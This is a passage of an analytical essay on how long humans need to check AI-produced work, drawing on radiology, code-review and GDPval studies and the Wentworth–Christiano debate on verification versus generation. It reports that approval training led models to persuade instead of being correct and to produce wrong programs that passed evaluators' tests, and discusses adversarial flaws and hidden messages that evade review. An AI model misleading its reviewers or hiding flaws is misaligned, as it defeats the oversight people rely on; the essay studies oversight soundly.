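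The researchers then repeated the training against general preferences with a newer model, the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward increase at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall. The programming task had a milder version of this flaw. About a third of the problem descriptions were incomplete, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

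This weakens the conclusion that ordinary training on approval makes AI work harder to check, at least to the extent Wen and colleagues reported. The comparison between the two sets of outputs still holds. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human reviews, and the important result for the relation between time and accuracy is that people with the same amount of time judged the second set less accurately, whatever made it more misleading.

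The corrected run also suggests that approval training is most dangerous when the model can't do the task well. When the model had the full passage, it learned to win approval by being right, but when most of the passage was missing, it could win approval only by learning to persuade. If this generalises, required review time should rise most on tasks that an AI system can't yet do well but is still rewarded for on the basis of people's impressions. This is an inference from one task and a few small models. Chandna and colleagues consider the underlying risk plausible for future models and say that optimising for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

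### Changing the time

In a pilot experiment, five experienced radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

Halving the reading time multiplied the misses by 2.7. The exponential curve predicts this increase if the normal reading time is about 2κ, in which case the radiologists caught 86% of major findings at normal speed and 63% at double speed. That would mean about seven in ten scans contained a major finding. If only four in ten did, the radiologists missed a quarter of these findings at normal speed and two-thirds at double speed, more than the half that the curve predicts. Hurrying may do more than shorten the search, for instance by making people skip whole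 steps. With only 22 misses in total, the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not the shape of the curve.

In *Lung lesions*, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988) tested four viewing times. They showed four observers chest X-rays from 40 patients with subtle cancers, 40 with obvious cancers and 40 healthy people. They compared detection rates at the point where observers wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases, so that being stricter about flagging X-rays would not look like being better at seeing cancers. Flagging 20% of the X-rays at random would also catch 20% of the cancers, so 20% is the baseline.

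| Viewing time | Subtle cancers detected | Obvious cancers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 30% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 74% | 98% |

Given a quarter of a second, observers caught most of the obvious cancers but did little better than chance on the subtle ones. Detection became considerably worse when observers had less than four seconds. Even when they could look for as long as they chose, they missed 26% of the subtle cancers, though they might have found some of these if they had kept looking. Still, the pattern fits a mixture of easy and hard errors better than a single κ. A time limit that hardly affects the detection of obvious mistakes can remove most of a reviewer's ability to find subtle ones.

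Lijo's experiment with fixed numbers of lookups applied the same design to drafts written for AI review, but the reviewer was an AI system. Applying the radiology results to people checking AI reports or code requires assuming that reading a document resembles searching an image. The direction of the effect probably carries over, but the time scale doesn't, because a report has no equivalent of the quarter-second glance that reveals an obvious tumour.

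### When more time does not help

Nodine and Mello-Thoms (2002), in *Time course of perception and decision making during mammographic interpretation*, tracked the eyes of three specialists and six trainees as they looked for suspicious lesions in 40 test cases. The specialists read 3,000 to 5,000 cases a year, while the trainees had read fewer than 1,000 in total. The specialists detected 71% of the lesions within 25 seconds, and the trainees detected 46% within 40 seconds. Fitting the exponential curve to these results gives a κ of about 20 seconds for a specialist and 65 seconds for a trainee, which means a trainee would need about three times as long to detect the same share of lesions.

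That calculation overstates the trainees' ability, because it implies that they could catch up by looking three times as long. Nodine and Mello-Thoms found that searching beyond the first phase of overall recognition turned up few new lesions and increased the risk of error. In another experiment, six radiology residents looked twice at the same 40 chest images. A second look alone did not improve their performance. But when circles marked the places where their eyes had rested for more than a second the first time, performance improved by 16% without additional false alarms. The residents had already looked at some of the nodules they missed, and they needed to know which places to reconsider.

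Eye tracking can separate errors that a reader never looked at from errors the reader saw but did not recognise. Diagnostic Imaging describes a study in which 13 radiologists searched CT scans for 157 lung nodules, taking 3 minutes and 16 seconds on average. They actively searched only about 27% of the lung tissue. Individual radiologists brought between 86 and 143 nodules into view and detected between 47 and 114. One reader brought 100 nodules into view and recognised 47 of them, while another brought 124 into view and recognised 103. More time could help the first reader cover the rest of the scan, but missing more than half of the nodules already in view is mainly a problem of skill.

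*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* compared how well people with different training found mistakes in radiology reports. Junior radiologists caught 80% of them, senior radiologists 78%, doctors from other specialties 66%, and people without medical training 38%. Seniority made no visible difference among radiologists, but knowledge of the field made a large difference. A layperson can notice that a report contradicts itself, but recognizing an anatomically implausible finding takes medical knowledge that more time with the report won't provide.

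### Half an hour with an AI agent

An experiment with professionals shows similar limits in the review of AI-assisted work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to complete a data-science assignment with an AI coding agent. The company had used the assignment to assess job applicants, who had several days and no AI. Participants had to build a model to predict which employees would leave, using data that did not record who had left, a gap stated in the instructions.

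When the researchers gave the agent the whole assignment at once, it invented a label for leaving from some columns of the data and then trained a model to predict that label from the same columns. The model appears to be about 90% accurate, but it has only relearned the rule used to create the label. Data scientists call this label leakage. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with label leakage. None of the 11 noticed, including four with high expertise by the study's measure. Only two participants in the study recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were experienced in data science.

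Participants had half an hour to both produce the work and understand it. Those who understood their own notebooks better completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the others. One expert gave the job to several agents, did not look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Expertise can shorten the review time required, but this expert did almost no review, although a time sheet would show half an hour of expert work. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding.

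Participants then had another 30 minutes, without AI, to improve a flawed plan and evaluate a flawed notebook. More than half of the participants caught most of the defects visible in the text itself. For example, 70% noticed that the analysis wrongly excluded people who had not adopted the tool it was about. But almost nobody caught defects that required comparing a claim with the evidence. In one place, the notebook reported near-zero correlations, such as −0.005, beside text explaining what a negative correlation would mean. None of the 20 participants pointed out that there was no effect.

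None of the 20 people caught the error, but that is compatible with a true catch rate of up to 14%, so it does not prove that the error was undetectable. Anyone who compared the number with the sentence could have seen the mismatch. Participants probably read the interpretation without checking it against the output, and more time spent reading the same way might have changed little. Two participants in the main task read the agent's output attentively but could not judge it. One said she couldn't really pick out issues but would keep reading.

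Participants' confidence did not predict the quality of their work either. Those who had trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were neither more complete nor more valid. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses. The sample was small and came from one company, and participants rated their own expertise. Because the study did not vary the time limit, it does not show how many of the 11 would have found the leakage in an hour or a day.

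### What logged minutes can predict

Outside experiments, reviewers choose how long to spend on each item, and the link between time and accuracy becomes much weaker. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a comparison made by a radiologist at a London hospital. The radiologist compared scans in which a colleague had missed something with scans of the same type that the same colleague had read correctly at a similar time of day. CT scans with a missed finding had taken 25.8 minutes on average, and those without had taken 25.0. X-rays had taken 1.2 minutes with a missed finding and 1.0 without. With only 57 missed findings, the comparison could have failed to detect a moderate effect, but there was no sign that the readers had rushed the scans they got wrong.

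In neuroradiology, by contrast, diagnostic errors were associated with longer interpretation times (Imaging Technology News, 2023). Difficult cases are a likely reason, because they take longer and produce more mistakes. In Lijo's model too, up to a point, a rational reviewer spends longer on drafts whose errors are harder to find but still catches fewer of them. Pooled data from easy and hard drafts would therefore show that longer reviews miss more errors, even though every extra minute helps on both kinds of draft.

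The neuroradiology errors were also associated with busier shifts. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports an average of 46.6 exams on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. Part of this difference would appear even if the error rate per exam stayed the same, because a shift with more exams has more chances for an error. The figures therefore don't show how much accuracy each radiologist lost by having less time per exam.

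Comparisons between reviewers are also hard to interpret. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of colon scans, relates each radiologist's polyp detection rate to their time spent on scans they judged normal. Spending 16% more time was associated with only a 1% higher detection rate. Most of these radiologists may already have spent long enough to find nearly everything they could recognise, or the faster ones may have been more skilled, which would hide the benefit of time. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a review by the radiologists Muroff and Berlin, who found no credible link between speed and accuracy in either direction. Those who doubt that speed causes errors argue that specialised training and familiarity with a type of scan make people both faster and more accurate.

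These results are compatible with the experiments. In an experiment, the same people do comparable work at different speeds, so κ stays roughly constant and the effect of time is visible. In hospital records, κ varies with the case and the reader, and the time spent varies with κ. Minutes per item can therefore predict changes in accuracy if the reviewers, the type of work and the method of checking stay the same. If a team that used to spend twenty minutes on each AI-written analysis now spends ten, and the analyses are no easier to check, it should expect to miss more errors. If the AI system has also changed, predicting accuracy requires a new estimate of κ, because the new system's errors may be harder to find, as they were in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

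Reviewers can also catch different shares of the errors in the same amount of time. Suppose that one reviewer has a κ of 5 minutes and another, with the trainees' disadvantage from the mammography experiment, has a κ of 16 minutes. After ten minutes, the first has caught 86% of the errors and the second 46%. A third reviewer, who lacks the knowledge to recognise the errors, has caught none and would catch none in an hour. A time log would show ten minutes for all three. A difference in review time doesn't establish a difference in quality either. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, radiologists checked 100 reports for errors. The fastest reader took 109 seconds per report and the slowest took 193, but from timing alone, the faster reader could be either more careless or more skilled.

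A sensible minimum review time is therefore difficult to set. The review article *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology* concludes that the evidence for such rules is lacking, and warns that limits without a scientific basis can do more harm than no limits. A time log is more useful for ruling out an adequate check than for confirming one. If reading a document's sources takes fifteen minutes and a reviewer approves it after three, the reviewer can't have read them all, however skilled. If the log shows thirty minutes, the reviewer had time to read the sources, but only a test with known errors can show whether they would have caught a mistake.

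## Output length and the number of claims to check

A longer piece of work takes more time to check because an error could be in more places. Suppose that a report contains one error, equally likely to be on any page, and that κ is 3 minutes per page. κ is then 30 minutes for a ten-page report and two hours for a forty-page report. The table applies the exponential detection curve to a one-hour review, using illustrative inputs.

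| Length | Chance of catching a single error in 60 minutes | Chance of catching all of three independent errors | Time needed for a 90% chance of catching a single error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | 86% | 65% | 69 min |
| 20 pages | 63% | 25% | 138 min |
| 40 pages | 39% | 6% | 276 min |

Longer reports usually contain more errors as well. With one error for every ten pages, an hour's review leaves an average of 0.14 errors in the ten-page report and 2.4 in the forty-page one, which is 18 times as many in a report four times as long. The review time needed to find every error also grows faster than length. For a 90% chance of finding them all, the reviewer needs 69 minutes for the short report and more than seven hours for the long one.

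Length has less effect on a decision to accept or reject the report. In an hour, the reviewer has an 86% chance of finding at least one of the four errors in the long report, the same as the chance of finding the only error in the short one. Length makes the decision less reliable when longer reports don't contain more errors, as when a long treatment protocol has a single wrong dose.

### Links between parts, and material outside the work

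This arithmetic treats each page separately, but some errors are contradictions between two passages. Ten pages form 45 pairs and forty pages form 780, so if any page could contradict any other, four times the length would require about 17 times as many comparisons. The pages in most pairs are unrelated, so the real growth is smaller, but a reviewer doesn't know in advance which pairs matter.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes the tasks involved in checking a scientific document. The reviewer has to identify the central claims, find the evidence for them, and recover the assumptions, including unstated ones. They also have to check that the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of limitations and contradictions. A reviewer may need only the abstract and a figure to form a first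 impression of whether a result is new or important. Ma argues that much of the effort goes into checking validity, because prose scatters the parts of an argument and every new reader has to reassemble them. A claim may appear in slightly different forms in the abstract and the conclusion while its evidence is in an appendix, and a limitation admitted on one page may undermine a claim on another. This is a position paper and doesn't measure how long each task takes.

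Checking can also require material outside the work. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) written by AI agents. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named an existing piece of code outside the proposed change. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. Pull requests by people showed a similar pattern. Farrag's method misses many such references, and the result is only a correlation. It does fit the experience that a ten-line change can take longer to check in a large system than in a small one.

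### The Cisco study

Many software teams limit the length of a code review, and the usual limits come from a study at Cisco. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers used a tool made by Smart Bear to review every change to a conferencing product. Smart Bear published an analysis of about 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line when they reviewed more than 200 lines at a time. The article recommends 200 lines per review, with an absolute maximum of 400, read at no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It suggests that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code. It also limits a session to one hour, mainly because 400 lines take an hour to read at 400 lines an hour.

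Defects per line is a misleading measure of how well people review, because it falls on larger changes if reviewers find a steady number of defects per hour and don't spend proportionally longer on those changes. The hourly rate at Cisco seems to have been steady. Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* quotes the full study as reporting fewer than 20 defects an hour in 94% of reviews, regardless of size. At the study's typical rate of 15 an hour, an hour spent on 200 lines yields 75 defects per thousand lines, and an hour spent on 1,000 lines yields 15, although the reviewer worked equally well both times. The finding about reading speed has the same problem, since defects per line are defects per hour divided by lines per hour.

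According to the study's guidelines, anything above 400 lines "overwhelms reviewers". But overwhelmed reviewers should find fewer defects per hour. A steady rate is closer to the page arithmetic above, where the reviewer of a long report finds errors just as quickly but leaves more of the report unchecked. If reviewers of large changes only lack time, giving them more would solve the problem, but if large changes overload their memory, it would be better to split the changes up.

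The study also had no count of the errors that reviewers missed, so it can't show what share they caught. Small changes may have yielded more defects per line because they contained more. In a sample of 300 reviews, 61% found no defects, and nobody knows how many of those changes were sound. Even so, Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a promotional summary, claims a yield of 70–90% for reviews that stay within the limits. SmartBear's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review* puts defect density at "almost zero after 400" lines. If that were true, most of the code at Cisco would have received almost no effective review, because even 400 lines in each of the 2,500 reviews would add up to less than a third of the 3.2 million lines.

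Counting the missed errors is difficult for independent researchers too. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, considered estimating the total number of defects from the overlap between reviewers' findings, but abandoned the idea partly because reviewers often found entirely different defects. Only 18% of the issues reviewers reported were true defects, while 60% concerned readability or coding style and 22% led to no change. At Cisco, any code change that would not have happened without the review counted as a defect, so the count may include many matters of taste, which are weak evidence of whether reviewers can catch serious errors.

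### Experiments with known errors

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, avoided the problem of the missing count by planting defects in real code. Fifty people, mostly professional developers, reviewed one small change and two large ones, taking as long as they thought necessary. In the table below, complexity is a standard count of the independent paths through the code. The last column gives an estimate of κ from fitting the exponential curve to the averages.

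| Change | Lines shown | Complexity | Average review time | Share of defects found | Estimated κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 12 | 8 min | 59% | 10 min |
| Large A | 490 | 57 | 24 min | 35% | 55 min |
| Large B | 233 | 83 | 27 min | 35% | 62 min |

Participants spent about three times as long on the large changes as on the small one, but they needed even more time. Based on the exponential curve, catching 90% of the defects would have taken about 22 minutes for the small change and more than two hours for either large one.

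Change A had twice as many lines as change B but a slightly lower κ, probably because much of it was moved code. Complexity matches κ much better than the number of lines does. Three changes are too few to establish a rule, and they contained different mixtures of defects. But one type of defect, swapped arguments in a function call, appeared once in the small change and twice in change A. In the small change, 76% of participants found it, compared with 38% and 32% for the two in change A.

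Baum and colleagues also found some evidence that people with a greater working memory capacity find more of the defects that require combining several parts of the code (a rank correlation of 0.24). They found no relation for other defects. Participants found about 12 defects an hour in the small change and 8 in the large ones, so the rate was not steady, unlike at Cisco, though the small change also had more defects per line. Fatigue was also a problem. The average time fell from 30 minutes for the first large change to 21 for the second, and the average number of defects found fell from 3.7 to 3.0. Many of the 92 people who reviewed the small change gave up before finishing both large ones.

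Attention is also uneven within a single review. In an experiment with 106 participants, *First Come First Served* (2022) planted two defects in different files and switched the order of the files. For one defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last rather than first. A reviewer with a 50% chance of finding it in the first file would have had about a 26% chance in the last. Position made no difference for the other defect. Average time per page or line can therefore hide that the end of a long piece of work received much less attention than the beginning.

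The evidence on reading speed supports slower review but does not establish a universal limit. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from developers who followed a structured personal process. After controlling for the developers' ability, they found that review speed still affected the share of defects removed. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects in code, so even reviews at that pace may have missed nearly half.

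NASA's records are less consistent. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) reports that before 1995, inspections that kept to the agency's recommended number of pages per hour found an average of 15.6 defects, while the others found 7.4. In later projects the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across both periods, inspections at the recommended pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort.

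The NASA records are also evidence against a strict limit on session length. Inspectors found an average of 23.6 defects in meetings longer than two hours and 7.1 in shorter ones. Only 36 meetings were that long, and they may have covered unusual material. In these meetings too, inspectors found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort, as we would expect if detection has diminishing returns. A limit based on efficiency can therefore stop a review while the reviewer is still finding errors.

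### The size of AI-written changes

AI agents don't necessarily submit larger code changes than people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests modified slightly fewer files on average, but the difference was negligible. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that fixes rejected by maintainers changed a median of 81 to 293 lines, depending on the reason for rejection and excluding cases where the agent produced no code. A typical rejected fix was therefore below Cisco's upper limit of 400 lines. When the fix was inadequate, a developer had to review a median of 103 changed lines to discover that it didn't work.

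Maintainers are less willing to accept large changes from agents than small ones. Farrag's review of earlier research includes two studies in which maintainers merged larger agent pull requests less often, and one of these found this for every agent it covered. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), maintainers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's, and took about as long to review each kind. Size was among the reasons for rejection. Rejecting a change that is too long to check is a sensible way to avoid false acceptances, but it also rejects some sound work.

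None of these studies shows whether the large changes that maintainers accepted contained more errors that reviewers missed. Acceptance doesn't prove that a change is correct, and an accepted change may have received very little scrutiny. In another study cited by Farrag, the median pull request had no comments on individual lines, whether an agent or a person had written it. The figures also come from GitHub projects, and AI laboratories may submit and review code differently. Even if changes stay the same size, an increase in their number can leave reviewers less time for each one.

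### When length changes the verdict

Length can influence judgement even when it adds nothing to check. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, with 458 people who had reviewed papers for the conference or overseen reviews. The researchers padded ten reviews of submitted papers by repeating summaries, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words without improving the content. Each participant rated either the original or the padded version of one review, with the paper available.

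The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. The largest gain on a single criterion was for coverage, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padded reviews covered nothing new. People who had overseen reviews also scored the padded versions higher, by 0.39 points. Because the trial compared versions of the same review, better content can't explain the higher scores. However, the trial did not measure whether people missed more errors, so it shows that they became more approving, but not necessarily that they became worse at telling good work from bad.

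Programmers had shown a similar weakness with early chatbots. Kabir and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found that 52% contained errors and 77% were longer than necessary. Participants still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones in more than a third of comparisons, partly because ChatGPT's seemed comprehensive. The error rate is out of date. The study also did not vary length separately from style, so the NeurIPS trial is better evidence that length itself has an effect.

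Favouring longer work is sometimes reasonable. Goldberg and colleagues cite research in which accepted journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations, so length may sometimes reflect effort. However, an AI system can produce long text without that effort. AI judges also tend to prefer longer answers, and training on their verdicts can teach models to write more. If the extra text contains new claims, the reviewer has more to check and may also feel less need to check it.

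The maintainers on GitHub accepted large changes less often, so the preference for length is not universal. This may be because maintainers have to keep working with the code they accept, while people rating a text are usually unaffected if it is padded or wrong.

### When length is a poor guide to checking time

Page counts are useful mainly for comparing the review time of work of the same kind, where the density and difficulty of the claims stay roughly constant. A two-page proof can take an expert days to check, while a program can recompute the totals in a fifty-page table within minutes. For work that consists of separate claims, a better estimate of review time is the number of claims multiplied by the time each one takes to check, plus the time needed to check how they fit together.

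Adding evidence to a document can make it longer but quicker to check. Suppose a ten-page report makes 60 claims without sources, and each takes five minutes to verify because the reviewer has to find the source first. Checking them all takes five hours. If the author puts the relevant source passage beside each claim, the report may grow to twenty pages, but if each claim then takes one minute to verify, the full check takes an hour. Ma similarly proposes that scientific authors do extra work to record how their claims and evidence connect, so that every later reader can check them more easily.

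The benefit of added explanation is less certain. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the code's author had written notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. AgileConnection attributes this to authors correcting their own mistakes as they wrote the notes, and reports that reviewers in a sample of the reviews still questioned the code. Conley suspects instead that the notes made reviewers less critical. Either explanation could account for the few reported defects, and only a count of the remaining defects could show which is right. An AI system's explanation can also make reviewers less critical, as the model's arguments did in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues.

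## Task length: whether checking cost grows more slowly than production cost

Page counts help to compare pieces of work of the same kind, but AI systems are also taking on longer jobs of many kinds. The human cost ratio then depends on how fast the time needed to check a job grows with the time an expert would need to do it. The simplest assumption is

required review time = aHᵇ,

where H is task length, a sets the level and b is the checking exponent. The human cost ratio then falls with task length if b is below 1 and rises if b is above 1.

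Small differences in b matter a great deal when task lengths vary widely. The table starts from the GDPval averages, 404 minutes of work and 109 minutes of review, and extends them to a task a hundred times as long. An expert would need 673 hours, or about four months, to complete that task. For illustration, the table assumes that a sound check of the average task requires 109 minutes.

| Checking exponent (b) | Required review time | Human cost ratio | Largest possible speed-up |
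|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 hours | 0.03 | 37× |
| 0.8 | 72 hours | 0.11 | 9.3× |
| 1 | 182 hours | 0.27 | 3.7× |
| 1.2 | 456 hours | 0.68 | 1.5× |
| 1.5 | 1,817 hours | 2.7 | 0.4× |

The last column is the speed-up if the AI system produced a perfect draft instantly and the expert still checked it in full. It is the inverse of the human cost ratio.

A low exponent doesn't protect accuracy if reviewers keep spending the same time on each job. If 109 minutes is enough to catch 90% of errors in the original task and b is 0.5, the exponential detection curve implies that 109 minutes on the long task catches only 21%. Catching 90% would now take 18 hours, even though the human cost ratio has fallen to a tenth of what it was. For a sound check, that ratio falls as tasks get longer whenever b is below 1, but the reviewer still has to spend more time than before if b is above 0.

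### The exponent depends on the verdict

The same work can have several checking exponents, because some questions about it take longer to answer than others. The ten-page and forty-page reports from the previous section are an example, assuming a report's length is proportional to the time it takes to write.

The exponent b is 0 if the expert only has to reject a report that contains any error, provided that errors are equally dense in long and short reports. It is 1 if the expert has to catch one particular error, such as a wrong dose. It is 1.3 if the expert has to find every error, and it could approach 2 if any passage could contradict any other.

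Better AI systems can raise the exponent b for decisions to accept or reject. If the system improves enough that a forty-page report contains only one error, as the ten-page report does, the expert has to search four times as much material to find it, so b is 1.

These differences explain some of the disagreement about whether checking is easier than producing. One person may take "checking" to mean noticing that work is bad, while another may take it to mean establishing that nothing is wrong with it.

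### Problems with short certificates

Leike holds that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including research. Theoretical computer science has precise examples in the class of problems called NP. For every problem in this class, a "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check quickly. Lecture slides from Stanford define a verifier as a procedure that always finishes and accepts some certificate for an input exactly when the true answer is "yes". If the question is whether a sudoku has a solution, the completed grid is the certificate.

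Checking is quick in this sense if the time it takes grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that for the hardest problems in NP, solving time grows much faster. Suppose that solving a puzzle of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and checking a solution takes n². Going from size 10 to size 20 multiplies the solving time by 1,024 and the checking time by 4, which corresponds to an exponent b of 0.2. For larger puzzles the exponent falls towards 0. Work of this kind would remain easier to check than to produce, however long the task.

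In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that such examples are selected for easy verification, since NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

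As several commenters pointed out, the counterexample compares writing one program of the author's choice with judging any possible program. One noted that a program with no loops or recursive calls is easy to recognise as halting. An author can choose to write only easy cases like this, but the judge has to rule on every program. The same commenter suggested that the real worry is someone who produces many incomprehensible solutions.

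Another example from the discussion is closer to professional work. A producer can easily make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. A judge who sees only the number has to factor it to check this, which is very hard when the number is large. But if the producer also provides the two primes, the judge only has to multiply them and test that each is prime, which a computer does quickly. The work is the same in both cases, but the required review time depends on whether the producer shares evidence it already had.

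One commenter also pointed out that, for a problem with a definite answer, the judge can always ignore the evidence, solve the problem independently and compare the results. Checking this way takes about as much work as producing the answer, so the human cost ratio can't go far above 1. If b is greater than 1, required review time grows faster than task length only until redoing the work becomes the quicker check.

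Redoing professional work often isn't enough to check it, so the cost of redoing it doesn't reliably limit the cost of checking. Two good architects will design different buildings, so a difference between their plans doesn't show that either is wrong. Even when there is one right answer, redoing the work is only as reliable as the expert. If an expert gets a task wrong one time in five and the AI system gets it wrong one time in ten, most of their disagreements will come from the expert's mistakes. Checking to a higher standard than the expert's own unaided work can take longer than doing the work.

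### Sending back what cannot be checked

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, replied to Wentworth that a judge doesn't have to rule on everything. Suppose somebody has to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile that is a millionth of an inch over would require precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a judge who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose halting depends on a deep question in mathematics and ask for one that obviously halts.

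This reply greatly weakens the counterexample, because people who delegate work rarely need a verdict on every possible submission. They need one submission that they can recognise as good. But the right to reject has costs, and GDPval's figures show the most direct one. If the AI system runs for M minutes, a review takes R minutes and each draft passes with probability w, an expert who keeps asking until a draft passes spends

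(M + R)/w

minutes on average, because it takes 1/w attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues used this formula to estimate what happens when experts retry without limit. GPT-4o's drafts beat the professional's work 12.5% of the time, so an expert would review eight drafts on average and take more than twice as long as by working unaided. GPT-5 would need 2.6 attempts, and the expert would be 1.39 times as fast as without it. Patwardhan and colleagues say that this is probably too pessimistic, since experts would improve their instructions after each failure and would review later drafts more quickly.

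The time spent on retries also grows with task length if longer drafts fail more often. In GDPval, AI systems had their highest win rates on tasks of up to two hours, and the rates declined steadily for longer ones. If the chance of passing halves when tasks become ten times as long, the expert reviews twice as many drafts for each accepted one, which adds 0.3 to the exponent. With a b of 0.8 for a single review, total checking time per accepted piece of work would then grow with an exponent of 1.1, faster than production time, even though the time for each review would still grow more slowly. Progress in AI counteracts this by raising the chance that a draft of a given length passes.

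Retrying can also make the accepted work less reliable, because every flawed draft is another chance for a false acceptance. If a judge accepts every sound draft and one in ten flawed drafts, 9% of the accepted work is flawed when half of all drafts are sound. With the same judge, 47% of the accepted work is flawed when only one draft in ten is sound.

Another drawback is that the judge rejects sound work. According to the Stanford slides, when a verifier doesn't accept, either the answer is "no" or the answer is "yes" and the certificate was wrong. A judge who rejects an argument because it is too hard to follow has learned nothing about whether its conclusion is true. This matters a lot if the only good solution is complicated, but little if there are many good solutions and some are easy to check.

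Wentworth's answer to Christiano concerns an adversary, someone who tries to get bad work accepted. Asking for a clearer case is less useful here, because the adversary looks for work that seems clear to the judge but is wrong. The adversary tries to fool both the judge's sense of what can be checked and any formal procedure. The same problem can arise with an AI system that has no hostile intentions. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on approval was enough to produce incorrect programs that passed evaluators' own tests.

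### Proving a fault and proving there are none

Christiano argues that most of the difficulty comes from an imbalance between attackers and defenders, because a defender has to examine every place where an attacker could have hidden a single flaw. Planting a flaw takes about the same effort in a large program as in a small one, but the effort of searching for it grows with the program. The checking exponent b for deliberate flaws should therefore be at least about 1, unless the expert can rule out whole sections without reading them.

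As a remedy, Christiano proposes that a second AI system search for faults while the expert judges only the ones it reports. Finding a security hole in a program is very hard, but checking a correct claim that a particular hole exists is usually easy. As evidence, he cites entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hid malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody had pointed them out.

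One commenter doubted that this is enough. A judge who can confirm every reported fault still doesn't know whether the list is complete, and to use the work, the judge needs to know that no serious faults remain. A system that can be trusted when it reports a fault may not be trustworthy when it reports none. Another commenter gave the example of checking that a plan contains no hidden message. Somebody who finds a message can show it to the judge, but there is no comparable evidence in the plan to show that it doesn't contain one.

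When an expert checks a single reported fault, b may be close to 0, since the expert often has to read only the few relevant lines and their surroundings. It may be 1 or more when the expert has to confirm that the work contains no faults. The statement that an expert can check AI work "easily" could refer to either task.

Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about what the lack of good counterexamples means. Christiano had not seen attacks that remained hard to recognise after an explanation. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen them is very weak evidence that they are rare. He pointed to juries, who hear each side explain the flaws in the other's case and still often seem to reach the wrong verdict. Another participant objected that juries may misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria, in which case their errors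 would be weak evidence about how well people can follow an argument.

Christiano suggested settling the question by looking for problems that take one, ten or a hundred hours to notice, in fields where somebody can eventually establish the truth. For example, a security researcher can prove that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it, even if the judge couldn't follow the reasoning. Comparing the time taken to notice each problem with the time taken to produce the software would come close to measuring b.

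Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about what standard a check has to meet. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't need to catch every problem. If they faced death for missing one, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that under the same threat nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He added that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegation to work, because it deters or exposes bad work over time. That is reasonable for routine work repeated many times, but less reassuring when a single missed error does most of the damage.

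In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy, not just easier than producing them. A commenter objected that these are completely different claims. The first row of the table above illustrates the difference. Checking takes a thirty-seventh of the time needed to produce the work, but that is still more than two working days.

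### The argument that checking is at least linear

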